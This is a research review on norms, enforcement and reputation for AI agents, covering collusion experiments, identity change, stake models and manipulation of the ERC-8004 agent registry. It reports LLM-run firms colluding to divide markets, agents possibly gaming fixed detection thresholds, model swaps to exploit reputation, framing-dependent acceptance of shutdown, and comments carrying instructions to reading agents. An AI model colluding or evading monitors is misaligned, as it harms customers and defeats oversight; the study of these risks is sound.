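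Unlike the agents in CoopEval, these agents were not told to maximise their own payoff. This may help explain why GPT-4o gave about two thirds of its tokens here but contributed only about one time in five in CoopEval's version without a mechanism. An agent working for a firm will usually have a goal, so how much it gives without one is a poor guide to how it will behave.

### Enforced rules and written rules

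If agents are reluctant to punish each other, software can do it for them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market where two firms each decided how much of two products to make. The firms could earn more by dividing the market so that each made a different product. This harms customers, so the norm was a ban on cooperation between the firms.

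The rules formed a "governance graph", a public file that listed a firm's possible standings and what moved it from one to another. A firm began in good standing and could receive a warning, then fines, then a suspension. One program looked for signs of market division in the firms' output, and another applied the penalties and recorded them in a permanent log. Fines took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm could earn credits towards a lower fine by competing again.

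Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this system with a market without rules and with one in which the firms' prompts included a ban on collusion. They ran each version 90 times with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs. They scored collusion from 0 to 4 based on how much the firms specialised, and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

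| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced the score for all six pairings. The written ban had mixed effects. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast agents but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini agents.

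The comparison does not isolate the effect of the fines, because firms under the enforced rules also received a notice every round with their current standing, the conduct under observation and advice on how to recover. The written ban never changed, so some of the improvement may have come from these reminders. *Punish and Voice*, a 2013 study of human players and simulated agents, suggests that the combination matters, since punishment promoted cooperation better when it came with a message about the norm. Testing notices without fines would help separate the two effects.

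The detection program also checked specialisation and market dominance, two of the measures used in the collusion score, so firms could have learned to avoid the signs of collusion without competing much harder. Lower profits suggest that they did compete more, but the fines reduced profits too. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to exploit fixed thresholds. Public rules in general have this drawback, because when a rule is precise enough to coordinate enforcers, agents can also see how close they can come to breaking it.

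The system worked more by correcting firms repeatedly than by deterring them from the start. It took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run. The researchers had also adjusted the penalties in pilot runs, although they stopped changing them before collecting these results.

Although the written ban failed, an instruction did work in the catering experiment of Sajja and colleagues, which used newer models: telling agents not to be the first to break their contract greatly reduced breaches. This may be because a contract states which payment is due, whereas two firms can gradually divide a market without either taking a step that looks like a violation. Newer models may also follow instructions better. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

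In the simulated market, the software bore the cost of punishing and controlled the firms' profits, so it collected every fine. An institution in an open network may have much less power. As *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out, sanctions work only if agents value what the institution controls. Suspension from a marketplace, for example, hurts a seller that depends on it but has little effect on one with customers elsewhere.

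### Norms that nobody designed

Norms can also emerge from interaction. Dafoe and colleagues note that institutions often develop without a central authority, as members of a group informally reward or punish each other. Norms that emerge this way can suit local conditions, but they are not necessarily good.

Vinitsky and colleagues saw this in their berry game. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and half got twice as much from green. Nobody preferred blue, yet some groups ended up planting mostly blue. If a few agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those that did not plant, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved. Soon an agent that planted another colour risked punishment, and its few red or green berries grew slowly. No agent could gain by abandoning the norm on its own, although if the whole group had switched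 to red or green, half the agents would have been better off and the others no worse off.

The blue norm was stable even though the group had a better alternative, as is universal defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Sanctions can stabilise almost any rule, and a public record of sanctions spreads bad rules as efficiently as good ones.

These agents were simple learners, but language models can also develop harmful patterns of behavior without being told to. The experiment on governance graphs built on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms run by language models divided a market without communicating. It is unclear whether this was a norm in the strict sense, which would require the firms to expect compliance and punish departures. But the study shows that a stable pattern among agents can benefit them at other people's expense.

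Emergent norms could also affect people directly. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes a hypothetical scenario of "implicit social scoring" by agents in social welfare. Such scoring might be hard to correct because there would be no written rule for a court or regulator to strike down.

### Who should write and change the norms

There is no agreement on who should write designed norms. One option is to let the agents decide, as in CoopEval, where the players voted on contracts. This can work when the rule benefits everyone with a vote, as a norm of giving does in the public goods game. But a norm that protects outsiders, such as the ban on collusion in the simulated market, needs support from somebody other than the agents it restrains. The two firms in that market would have had little reason to vote for the ban, since their combined profits were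 about 16 per cent lower with enforcement.

Uncertainty can sometimes create support for a norm. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* draws on an argument by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock that people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on general rules if they don't know what position they will be in later. An agent that sells this week and buys next week might well support a ban on collusion. The paper proposes a constitution for agents that manage buildings, which would set out how to change ordinary rules such as energy tariffs and access rights. The constitution would bind every agent admitted to the system, whoever built it, and would be harder to amend than the ordinary rules. Compliance would be checked using a computer simulation of the building, though the paper warns that faulty sensors or errors in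 the simulation would make enforcement unreliable.

AI companies have the expertise to build such systems, and the legal scholar Noam Kolt sees an opportunity for them and policymakers to do so while the technology is young. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that companies should not own or operate the legal infrastructure that governs their own agents, because that would be a conflict of interest. It also argues that the infrastructure should work with existing courts, legislatures, regulators and police.

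*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes taking norms from the law by designing AI systems to follow legal rules and principles. Legislatures and courts already have procedures for changing the law, so agents would not need a separate legislature. But the law does not cover every local matter, such as how many requests an agent may reasonably send to a shared service. The paper presents this approach as a complement to regulation, which would still have to hold people and companies liable for harm.

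Website operators already set many of the rules that agents face. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) objects that these rules often began as measures against older kinds of bots and can block agents that would help their users. It argues that people should ordinarily be able to use a service through an agent, and that platforms should have to justify restrictions by pointing to actual or reasonably expected harm. In return, agents would have to disclose whom they act for and for what purpose. But an operator might reply that it pays for the traffic and can't wait for a public debate before limiting an overload.

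Edelman and colleagues put more weight on how a norm can be justified than on who writes it. Drawing on social contract theory, they suggest asking whether members could justify a norm to each other, and whether a proposed change would let the group reach better outcomes more reliably. A group could use this test to reject the blue-berry norm, since switching to red or green would help half the members and harm none. The test is less useful for choosing between red and green, because each favours a different half of the group.

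### How a newcomer learns the norms

An agent that joins a group could learn the rules by reading them. In the design proposed by *Think Before You Act* (2026), a program fetches the applicable rules from a server before each call to the language model and adds them, with reasons, to the agent's instructions. The agent always has the current rules and doesn't have to break one to discover it. But knowing a rule doesn't give an agent a reason to follow it, as the written ban on collusion showed.

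A rule's text may also leave out how the group applies it. Edelman and colleagues give the example of AI moderators that enforce a ban on slurs even when the speakers belong to a minority that has reclaimed the words. They suggest that agents could learn norms from a few demonstrations by looking for shared behaviour that members' individual desires do not explain. If every agent on a shared service pauses between requests, even though pausing slows it down, a newcomer could infer that the group expects agents to pause. It would learn a harmful norm in the same way. Training on older material carries a similar risk. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that machines may perpetuate norms that people have abandoned.

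A public record of sanctions shows which rules the group actually enforces, but successful norms produce few sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped their classifiers from learning after a fixed period because groups that kept learning did well at first and then declined. The classifiers may have forgotten how to judge offences that agents no longer committed. Similarly, a newcomer to a well-behaved group may see no offences to learn from.

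Silly rules may help agents tell whether a group enforces its norms. In a 2019 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, groups with pointless rules that imposed little burden coped better when members became unsure whether the group would enforce important rules. Each minor rule gave members another chance to see how the group treated offenders. A newcomer could use the same evidence to judge whether a norm carries a real penalty before it risks much by relying on others to comply.

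If the newcomer is also expected to punish, it has to learn when and how severely to do so. A study of people, *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, calls the rules about punishment "metanorms" and notes that they vary considerably between societies. An agent that punishes more harshly than its new group expects may itself look like an offender, as the agents in CoopEval did when they defected against known cheats.

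## Reputation when an agent can change its identity

A group that punishes cheats by refusing to deal with them must be able to recognise them when they return. A name is usually enough to identify a person, but an AI agent's owner can rename it or run a completely different agent under the same name.

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, describe reputation as having two functions. It helps partners predict an agent's conduct, and it punishes bad conduct with lost business. Both functions depend on a link between the record and whoever acts next time, and an owner can break that link in several ways. Suppose the haulier's agent has built up a record over a year of swaps:

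| What changes | Does the record still predict conduct? | Who loses business if the record is bad? |
|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt, same name | Not reliably | The same owner |
| Memory erased, same name | Partly | The same owner |
| New owner, same name | Not reliably | The buyer, not the seller who earned the record |
| Same agent, new name | Yes, but partners can't find it | Nobody |

The retailer can't see most of these changes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) warns that a dishonest owner could earn a high reputation with one model and then secretly swap in a malicious one.

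An agent can also drift without anyone replacing any part of it. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) proposed five measures of whether an agent remains the same, including whether it remembers earlier steps and whether it returns to its original state after a disturbance. In their experiments, agents' descriptions of themselves moved further from the initial description as an interaction went on. This doesn't prove that the agents would have treated a partner differently, and a reputation has to predict how an agent will treat its partners.

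### The case against agent reputations

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation is the wrong tool for governing such agents. They list eight conditions that a reputation system needs. The party with the reputation must persist, behave consistently and meet others repeatedly. Both it and the community must remember what happened, and others must be able to observe its conduct. A fall in reputation must harm it, and a new identity must be hard to obtain. Others must also learn from seeing it punished.

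People roughly meet these conditions because they have bodies that last, feel pain and can't be copied. Agents built on language models don't, because their owners can replace their parts one by one, switch their persona with a prompt, detach their memory and copy them at almost no cost. Hu and colleagues compare giving such an agent a reputation to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which one person has several identity states with gaps in memory between them. The score is attached to a name, but a different actor may be using that name each time. They conclude that protocols should constrain and monitor agents as they act, instead of rating and punishing them afterwards.

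One reply is that companies have no bodies either, yet they respond when customers go elsewhere because their owners lose money. Reputation could discipline the haulier's agent in the same way. The firm chooses the model, writes the prompt and collects the earnings, so the firm, rather than the agent, has to remember and care. This answers the objections about memory and suffering, but not the objection that names are easy to replace, since a firm that can abandon its agent's name has little reason to protect it.

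Another reply is that some language models do respond to the prospect of a reputation, whatever they feel. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put three models in a simulation where each had to earn credits to pay its running costs. Each model chose between different ways to split credits or tasks with another model. In one version the other model would not learn of the choice, and in another all future partners would see it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave away more when their choices were public. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed, because it already valued most partners' credits as much as its own.

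The same experiment shows that this response could be fragile. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown in exchange for 10,000 extra credits for a copy when the prompt called the copy its "continuation", but almost never when the prompt called the same copy a "fork". An agent's concern for its successor's reputation might also depend on wording. Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can alter current models' behaviour dramatically, so results from one setting may not predict behaviour in another.

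The alternative that Hu and colleagues prefer also has a gap. A protocol can stop invented traffic records only if a program can recognise them, and partners rely on reputation mostly where no such test exists. The objection that names are cheap is therefore the most serious one, and its strength depends partly on how much a new name costs.

### When a good name is worth cashing in

Suppose a trusted agent earns 10 a round, while a newcomer earns 4 a round for its first five rounds and 10 after that. An agent that abandons its name then loses 6 a round for five rounds, or 30 in total. If it can cheat a customer out of 50 and start again under a new name, it comes out 20 ahead. It will stay honest only if cheating would also lose it a deposit, called a stake, of more than 20.

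That calculation assumes victims always detect the fraud. If they detect only half of frauds, the expected loss is half the sum of 30 and the stake, so the stake must exceed 70. An owner can also prepare a second name before cheating under the first, which reduces the loss from switching.

*Tempting the Agent* turns this reasoning into a general model. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe an agent's reputation. The level F is how well customers rate the agent, and the maturity M is how much evidence supports the rating. A perfect score from two customers attracts less business than the same score from two thousand. F and M determine v, the value that customers entrust to the agent each round.

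In each round, the agent either serves its customers or cheats them. If it serves them, it earns a fee f on each unit of value and chooses how much effort to make. Effort costs money now but improves F later. If it cheats, it takes a share θ of the value, loses a stake of s per unit and pays a fixed cost k to recover. It then continues with a damaged reputation or a new name. Honest agents also bear a cost, because money locked up as a stake can't earn a return elsewhere. If that cost is a for each unit of stake, and effort is left out, honesty pays when

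(θ − s)v − k + βV(after cheating) ≤ (f − as)v + βV(after serving).

V is the most the agent can earn from then on, and β is the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one. The difference between the two sides is the agent's temptation to cheat.

An agent with a better reputation has more future business to lose, but customers also entrust it with more that it can steal. If reputations change very slowly and there is no stake, the temptation to steal grows with reputation whenever θ is greater than f/(1 − β), the value of collecting the fee forever.

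Suppose the fee is 6 per cent, a cheat can take 70 per cent, a new name costs 0.05, and the agent values each round at 90 per cent of the one before. These figures come from the model's numerical examples. A new name starts with reputation and maturity of 0.01, so it handles only 0.01 units a round. In the limiting case where reputations don't change at all, the formula gives these lifetime payoffs:

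| Value handled per round | Serve, no stake | Cheat, no stake | Serve, 10% stake | Cheat, 10% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.655 | 0.570 | 0.555 |

Without a stake, the small agent stays honest but the large one cheats, even though it will never do more than a tiny amount of business under its new name. Cheating becomes worthwhile once an agent handles more than about 0.45 units a round. A stake of about 8 per cent is enough to keep even the largest agent honest. But an agent that cares only about the present round would need a stake of about 61 per cent, because losing future business does not deter it. Whoever sets the stake therefore needs to know how patient the agents are.

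The stake can also be unnecessary if the agent is patient. If the agent valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before, collecting the fee forever would be worth 1.2 per unit, more than the 0.7 it could steal. A longer record would then make it more trustworthy.

The model also shows that a market should not let an agent keep its record after cheating. Suppose a rating system treats a theft as one more bad review, and each new review counts for 10 per cent of the score. An agent with a perfect score that steals from a customer still has a score of 0.9, and it keeps its maturity. In the numerical results, agents generally had reason to cheat in fewer situations when cheating forced them to start again from nothing. The ease of getting a new name is therefore only part of the problem, because a forgiving record can protect a cheat better than a new name would.

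Stakes can substitute for a persistent identity because an agent caught cheating loses the money at once, whatever name it uses next. But somebody must still decide whether it cheated. *Tempting the Agent* also proves that a larger stake never increases the effort of an agent that always stays honest, and may reduce it, because business becomes less profitable. In the paper's model, the best stake is therefore the smallest one that prevents cheating. The model has not been compared with data from real markets, and it leaves out random ratings and owners who run several agents at once.

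### Gossip among language models

Reputation can work well in simulations where names are permanent. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepuNet, a system for groups of language-model agents. Each agent keeps an opinion of every partner it has met and of how others see the agent itself. Each opinion has a score from −1 to 1 and a sentence or two of description, such as a remark that an agent puts its own interests first.

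After each encounter, the agents update their opinions and decide whether to tell others about their partner and whether to stay connected to it. An agent that hears gossip about a stranger can form an opinion but can't connect to the stranger until they have met. The models make all these decisions from prompts, with no fixed formula for calculating a reputation.

Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in the prisoner's dilemma, in a game about sharing a collective resource, and in an investment game similar to the trust game in CoopEval. In all three, cooperation lasted with RepuNet and broke down without it. Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off agents that exploited others. Removing any one part of the system reduced cooperation.

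These results contrast with the low scores of both reputation systems in CoopEval. One likely reason is that RepuNet's agents could choose their partners, so they could punish a cheat by breaking the connection. Agents in CoopEval could punish one only by defecting, which damaged their own records. Opinions in RepuNet also came with a description, so an agent could record that a partner had defected in retaliation. The two experiments differ in other ways, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

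Unlike people, RepuNet's agents seemed to prefer passing on good news to bad, which is a weakness in a system meant to warn others about cheats. The bigger limitation is that every opinion refers to an agent by a fixed ID and name. In the simulations, an exploitative agent could not leave its cluster of enemies and return under a new identity.

A result in evolutionary game theory by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, which Hu and colleagues cite, suggests how much this could matter. Reputation can sustain cooperation only if the probability of knowing a partner's reputation is greater than c/b, where c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the partner. In the data swap, sending the real file costs 1 and gives the partner 2, so agents must know the reputations of more than half their partners. If half of all partners have new names, agents can't exceed this threshold even with perfect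 gossip.

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), a review, cites further studies in which gossip stabilises cooperation despite incomplete information and noisy feedback. But it finds that researchers have not fully worked out how to link a user, the code that acts for them and responsibility for what that code does.

### Ratings that expire

If the model behind a name can change at any time, recent evidence should count for more than old evidence. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cairn, a service that applies this rule to agents' ratings of tools, data sources and other agents. An agent checks a score before an interaction and submits a rating afterwards.

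The rating runs from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless, and a written rubric describes what each level means. The rater also gives the evidence a weight, such as 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection without use. A rating r with weight w adds wr to the good evidence, G, and w(1 − r) to the bad evidence, B. Both totals halve every three days. Cairn then calculates:

- average = (1 + G)/(2 + G + B)
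- confidence = (G + B)/(G + B + 3)
- score = confidence × average + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

Cairn gives an unrated agent a score of 0.5 with a confidence of 0, which distinguishes it from an agent with mixed reviews. One rating of 0 lowers a new agent's score only to 0.458, so a single false rating does little damage. Ten perfect ratings raise the score to 0.82. If no more arrive, it falls to 0.72 after three days and 0.56 after nine. By then the confidence is just below 0.3, the level at which Cairn stops recommending an agent. A replacement model therefore benefits only briefly from its predecessor's record.

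Bad evidence expires just as quickly. Ten ratings of 0 lower the score to 0.18, but after nine days without new ratings it is back to 0.44. A cheat can get much of the benefit of a new name by waiting, and an honest agent that works only once a month never builds a record. The three-day half-life suits a web service that may break on any given day better than a firm that might plan a large fraud.

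Chard and colleagues simulated several attacks using a slightly more cautious version of the score. The scores of unreliable agents matched their true accuracy to within 0.017 on average. The system also detected 95 per cent of the agents that answered correctly at first and then began to give wrong answers. Detection depended on agents continuing to deal with agents they suspected. When they avoided every agent with a low score, the system received no new evidence and missed nearly all the liars.

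The ratings became unreliable once honest raters lost their majority. As the number of slanderers approached the number of honest raters, the system began to flag almost every honest agent. One owner can create a dishonest majority by using many names, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports widespread manipulation of this kind in a live registry. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that no useful reputation score can both treat all names alike and resist false identities, so a better scoring formula can't completely remove this weakness.

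Chard and colleagues also tested the rubric on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. They took the 5,000 most active commenters and had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate about three comments from each. It gave 73 per cent of the agents an average above 0.65 and 10 per cent an average below 0.35. It also flagged 18 comments containing instructions for the agents reading them. The ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes or "karma". Claude Sonnet then rated 3,306 of the same comments, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with Gemma's.

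The study shows that two models can largely agree on which comments are good, and that popularity measures something other than quality. But the agents did not rate each other, and nobody checked whether agents with good comments kept their promises or were still writing good comments a month later. Low scores mostly reflected weak reasoning, little effort and self-promotion, not attacks. Each agent had only three comments, so Cairn's formula would have moved any agent's score by at most 0.07.

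### Separate records for separate tasks

A reputation can also mislead when an agent is good at one task and bad at another. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. Each card also records how strictly the results were checked, since passing an automated test is weaker evidence than passing an expert's review.

In one example, a customer needs a security audit for a financial program holding $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a success rate of 92 per cent, and automated scanners have checked 10 of its security tasks. Another has completed only 50 debugging tasks, but experts have reviewed 30 of its security audits and approved 85 per cent of them. A single overall score would rank the first agent higher, but the cards rank the second higher, and the system would either reject the first or require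 a larger stake from it.

In the data swap, this would stop the haulier's punctuality in paying invoices from counting as evidence that its traffic records are reliable. But each card would also cover fewer tasks. An agent with 100 completed tasks split evenly across ten cards would have only ten on each, so it would be a newcomer more often. Honesty may also carry over between tasks better than skill does, in which case splitting the record discards useful evidence about whether an agent cheats.

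Chishti and colleagues have not tested the design. They leave open how to measure the strictness of a check and how to stop agents and reviewers from conspiring to approve bad work.

### Attaching the record to the owner

The two functions of reputation may need separate records. Evidence of skill applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and tools, and should lose weight when any of these changes. The punishment for cheating should reach the owner, who keeps the money and decides whether to replace the agent.

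Ramil and colleagues propose an identity that combines a fingerprint of the model, a profile of its behaviour, cryptographic keys and a signed, time-limited authorisation from a responsible person. The behavioural profile is meant to show partners that the model has been swapped, even if the owner reports the old fingerprint. However, a model that behaves normally until it has something worth stealing might still match the profile.

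An owner's record makes isolated cheating much more expensive. Suppose a firm runs ten agents like the one in the illustration, and partners treat all ten as newcomers after one commits fraud. The fraud still brings in 50 but now costs the firm 300. But if the firm cheated with all ten agents at once, it would gain 500 for the same cost. Owner records therefore deter a large fraud only if the owner can't start again after five rounds, for example because partners exclude it permanently. That depends on whether its directors can escape the old record by registering a new company.

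A public record under an owner's legal name also exposes the owner's dealings. Competitors could learn from the haulier's ratings which data it sells, how often and to whom. An intermediary could keep the legal name private and issue each owner one permanent pseudonym. But a long enough list of transactions can reveal who is behind a pseudonym, and the intermediary would know everyone's identity. Cryptographic proofs could hide the underlying evidence, and random noise could protect private data, but Chishti and colleagues note that the proofs require extra computing and the noise makes checks less reliable.

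Newcomers pay for most of these protections. In the illustration, an honest newcomer loses the same 30 as a returning cheat. A market could deter the fraud without a stake by extending the trial period to nine rounds, but every honest newcomer would then lose 54. A stake of slightly more than 20 would cost honest agents less, but only owners with that much money to lock up could provide it. Owner records also favor established firms, whose new agents would be trusted from the first day, unlike a new firm's.

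Chishti and colleagues suggest that newcomers could begin with low-risk tasks in a restricted environment or complete demonstration tasks. Such tasks can show that an agent is competent, but not that it will stay honest when a customer entrusts it with enough money to make cheating worthwhile.

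## ERC-8004: a public registry of agent reputations

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for keeping agents' reputation records on a blockchain, where anyone can register an agent, rate one and read all the ratings. If a company that runs a marketplace kept the records instead, agents outside that marketplace would have to trust it not to alter or withhold them.

Ethereum runs programs called smart contracts as well as recording payments. Developers propose common formats for these programs in Ethereum Requests for Comment, or ERCs. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a way for agents from different organisations to find and hire each other without already trusting each other. Its authors come from Google, the Ethereum Foundation, the wallet company MetaMask and the exchange Coinbase, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for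 trustless agents*. The system went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain and Base, two networks with lower fees.

People and agents act on these networks through wallets, which are accounts with a public address and a secret key. Anyone can create any number of wallets without giving a name, but each new entry in the ledger costs a small fee.

The standard describes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing the agent. The reputation registry collects ratings from customers. The validation registry is for checks by third parties, which might repeat a task, verify a cryptographic proof of the result or rely on attested hardware. De Rossi and colleagues wanted the protection to match the stakes. Customer ratings might be enough for ordering a pizza, but a medical diagnosis would need stronger checks.

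### From registration to rating

Suppose the haulier now sells its traffic records. It sends a registration from its wallet, and the identity registry issues a token, a digital certificate of ownership, with the agent's number, say 22. The haulier puts a file on its website with the agent's name, a description of the records and an address where other agents can reach it. It then links to the file from its registry entry.

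The retailer's agent finds number 22, reads the file and any earlier ratings, and orders a week of records. It pays through a separate system, because ERC-8004 does not handle payments. After the records arrive, it sends a rating to the reputation registry, perhaps a value of 95 with the tags "accuracy" and "traffic". It can also link to a file with the details.

| Step | What the registries store | What they only link to or leave out |
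|---|---|---|
| Registration | Agent's number, owner's address, payment address, link to the file | The file with the agent's name, description and services |
| Task and payment | Nothing | The order, the traffic records and the payment |
| Rating | Reviewer's address, value, two tags, whether the reviewer has withdrawn it | An optional file with the date, the task and proof of payment |

The link to the rating file comes with a hash, so readers can tell if somebody changes the file later. But the file may disappear, and the rating counts even if the file never existed. The retailer can withdraw its rating, which marks it as withdrawn but doesn't delete it. Anyone can attach a reply, so the haulier could respond to a complaint with evidence of a refund. Nothing in the process checks whether the traffic records were genuine. The ratings also stay with number 22 even if the haulier changes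 the model behind it or sells the token to another firm.

The rules for rating agents changed before the launch. In the first draft, an agent that accepted a task also gave its customer permission to rate it. A later revision, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The contracts now in use have neither restriction, so any wallet can rate an agent, except the agent's owner and authorised operators, and the rating can be almost any number, positive or negative.

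Requiring an agent's permission to leave feedback stopped strangers from attacking its score, but it also let the agent refuse customers who might complain. Dropping the rule therefore protects honest critics as well as malicious ones. The rule never prevented an owner from inventing satisfied customers, since the owner could authorise its own wallets.

### Registrations without agents

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues examined every registration and rating on the three networks up to 13 May 2026. They counted 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 ratings.

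| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file listing a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations do not lead to a working agent. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of registrations had no link to a file, as did 37 per cent on Base. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid but few listed a service. The same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", was used for 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on that network. The study's summary describes the listed services as live, but the study mainly tested whether the file declared one, so the share that worked may be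 even lower.

An empty registration can have an honest purpose. Somebody may reserve a number for later use, and some platforms register agents in bulk for their customers. One account on Base received 6,975 tokens and passed 6,909 on to other addresses. Empty registrations cause harm when people treat the number of registrations as a measure of how many agents are operating.

### How the study detected coordination

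A new wallet can't submit a rating until somebody sends it money for the fee. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to the one that first funded it, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on. Their test flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same source, and it also linked wallets across the three networks.

A shared source of money suggests a common owner but does not prove it. For example, unrelated customers of an exchange may receive withdrawals from the same wallet. The study does not mention excluding exchanges' wallets, and it gives no error rate. The test can also miss coordinated reviewers, because an owner can fund each wallet from a different source.

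The largest groups are unlikely to have arisen by chance, given how they behaved. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all those on the network. Nearly three quarters of these ratings had the same value, 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. 79 of the wallets did nothing after that.

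Ratings that cite a payment are harder to interpret. The test flagged 713 of the 770 on Base, which Xiong and colleagues take as a sign that claimed payments don't help show whether a rating is genuine. However, they also traced 669 of the 770 to real payments, almost all into a shared escrow account, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings cited a real payment. The reviewers may have paid their own agents or cited other people's payments, but some could be honest customers whose wallets the same platform had funded.

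Coordination also did not always raise scores. Among Ethereum agents that still had some ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the median change was a drop of 11 points, which suggests that the flagged ratings had inflated their scores. On BNB Smart Chain, the scores of such agents rose by a median of 9.1 points. Some of the flagged ratings there may come from automated services that rate large numbers of agents, rather than from owners praising their own agents.

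The percentages of flagged reviewers are therefore best read as rough estimates. The finding that a few sources produced most of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain is much firmer, because one group accounts for most of those ratings.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that an average score must meet before an agent can rely on it, and found that the registry met none of them.

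Ratings can be compared only if they measure the same thing on the same scale. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of these were revenues, with a typical value of around 1,600. Other entries recorded response times, for which a lower number is better. Selecting ratings by tag does not solve the problem, because reviewers used the tag "review" for both five-point and hundred-point scales. Scores were also nearly uncorrelated between networks, with a correlation of 0.05 among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base.

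A few dishonest ratings must not be able to move the score at will. The registry's summary function returns the mean, which a single extreme rating can move to any level. Suppose nine customers each give the haulier's agent 90 and a competitor gives it −10,000. The mean is (9 × 90 − 10,000)/10, or −919. The median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, is still 90.

If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, one more rating of (n + 1)t − nm moves the mean to any target t. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have brought the mean down to 0.

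Limiting values to between 0 and 100 reduces the effect of each false rating. The competitor's −10,000 would count as 0, and the haulier's mean would fall only to 81. But most agents have so few ratings that even values within this range can change their scores. The typical agent below a threshold of 90 needed only one extra rating of 100 to cross it.

The median has a similar weakness. It withstands false ratings only while they are a minority, so the competitor could bring it down to 0 by submitting ten zeros against the nine honest ratings. Agents on Base averaged only 4.3 ratings each, so forming a majority was rarely difficult. A better formula raises the number of false ratings an attacker needs, but each one must also be expensive to submit.

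The third condition is that each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify. On every network, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings cited neither a payment nor a task. On Base, 93.8 per cent of reviewers had never made a payment of the kind the study could trace. Their ratings may still be genuine, because they might have used a free service or paid in some other way, but a reader can't tell these ratings apart from invented ones.

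Finally, faking a score must cost more than the faker can gain. The median fee for a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. The ten zero ratings in the example would cost less than three cents on Base. Half of the agents on Base with traceable payments had received more than $0.70, about 259 times the median fee for a rating there.

Past income is only a rough guide to what someone could gain by faking ratings, and Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether false ratings had caused anyone to lose money. Most of the sums were tiny at the time, but they could grow, and *AgentValve* points out that a score does not limit how much a buyer's agent may risk by relying on it.

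### Six recommendations

The study's first recommendation concerns identity. The standard should define one test for whether an agent is live, and search tools should hide agents that fail it. The other five deal with ratings:

- A public list of tags should fix each tag's unit, its range and whether a higher value is better, with one tag reserved for an overall rating.
- The summary should use a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values. It should also limit each reviewer's influence, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
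- Each rating should refer to a verified payment or task. If that is too strict at first, the summary should at least count ratings with and without evidence separately.
- Influence should cost more as the stakes rise. Reviewers could lose a stake if a dispute goes against them, or ratings could carry weight according to the amount paid.
- The standard should include a default filter that groups reviewers by funder or verified identity and limits the influence of each group. Owners would also be unable to rate their agents from wallets in the same group.

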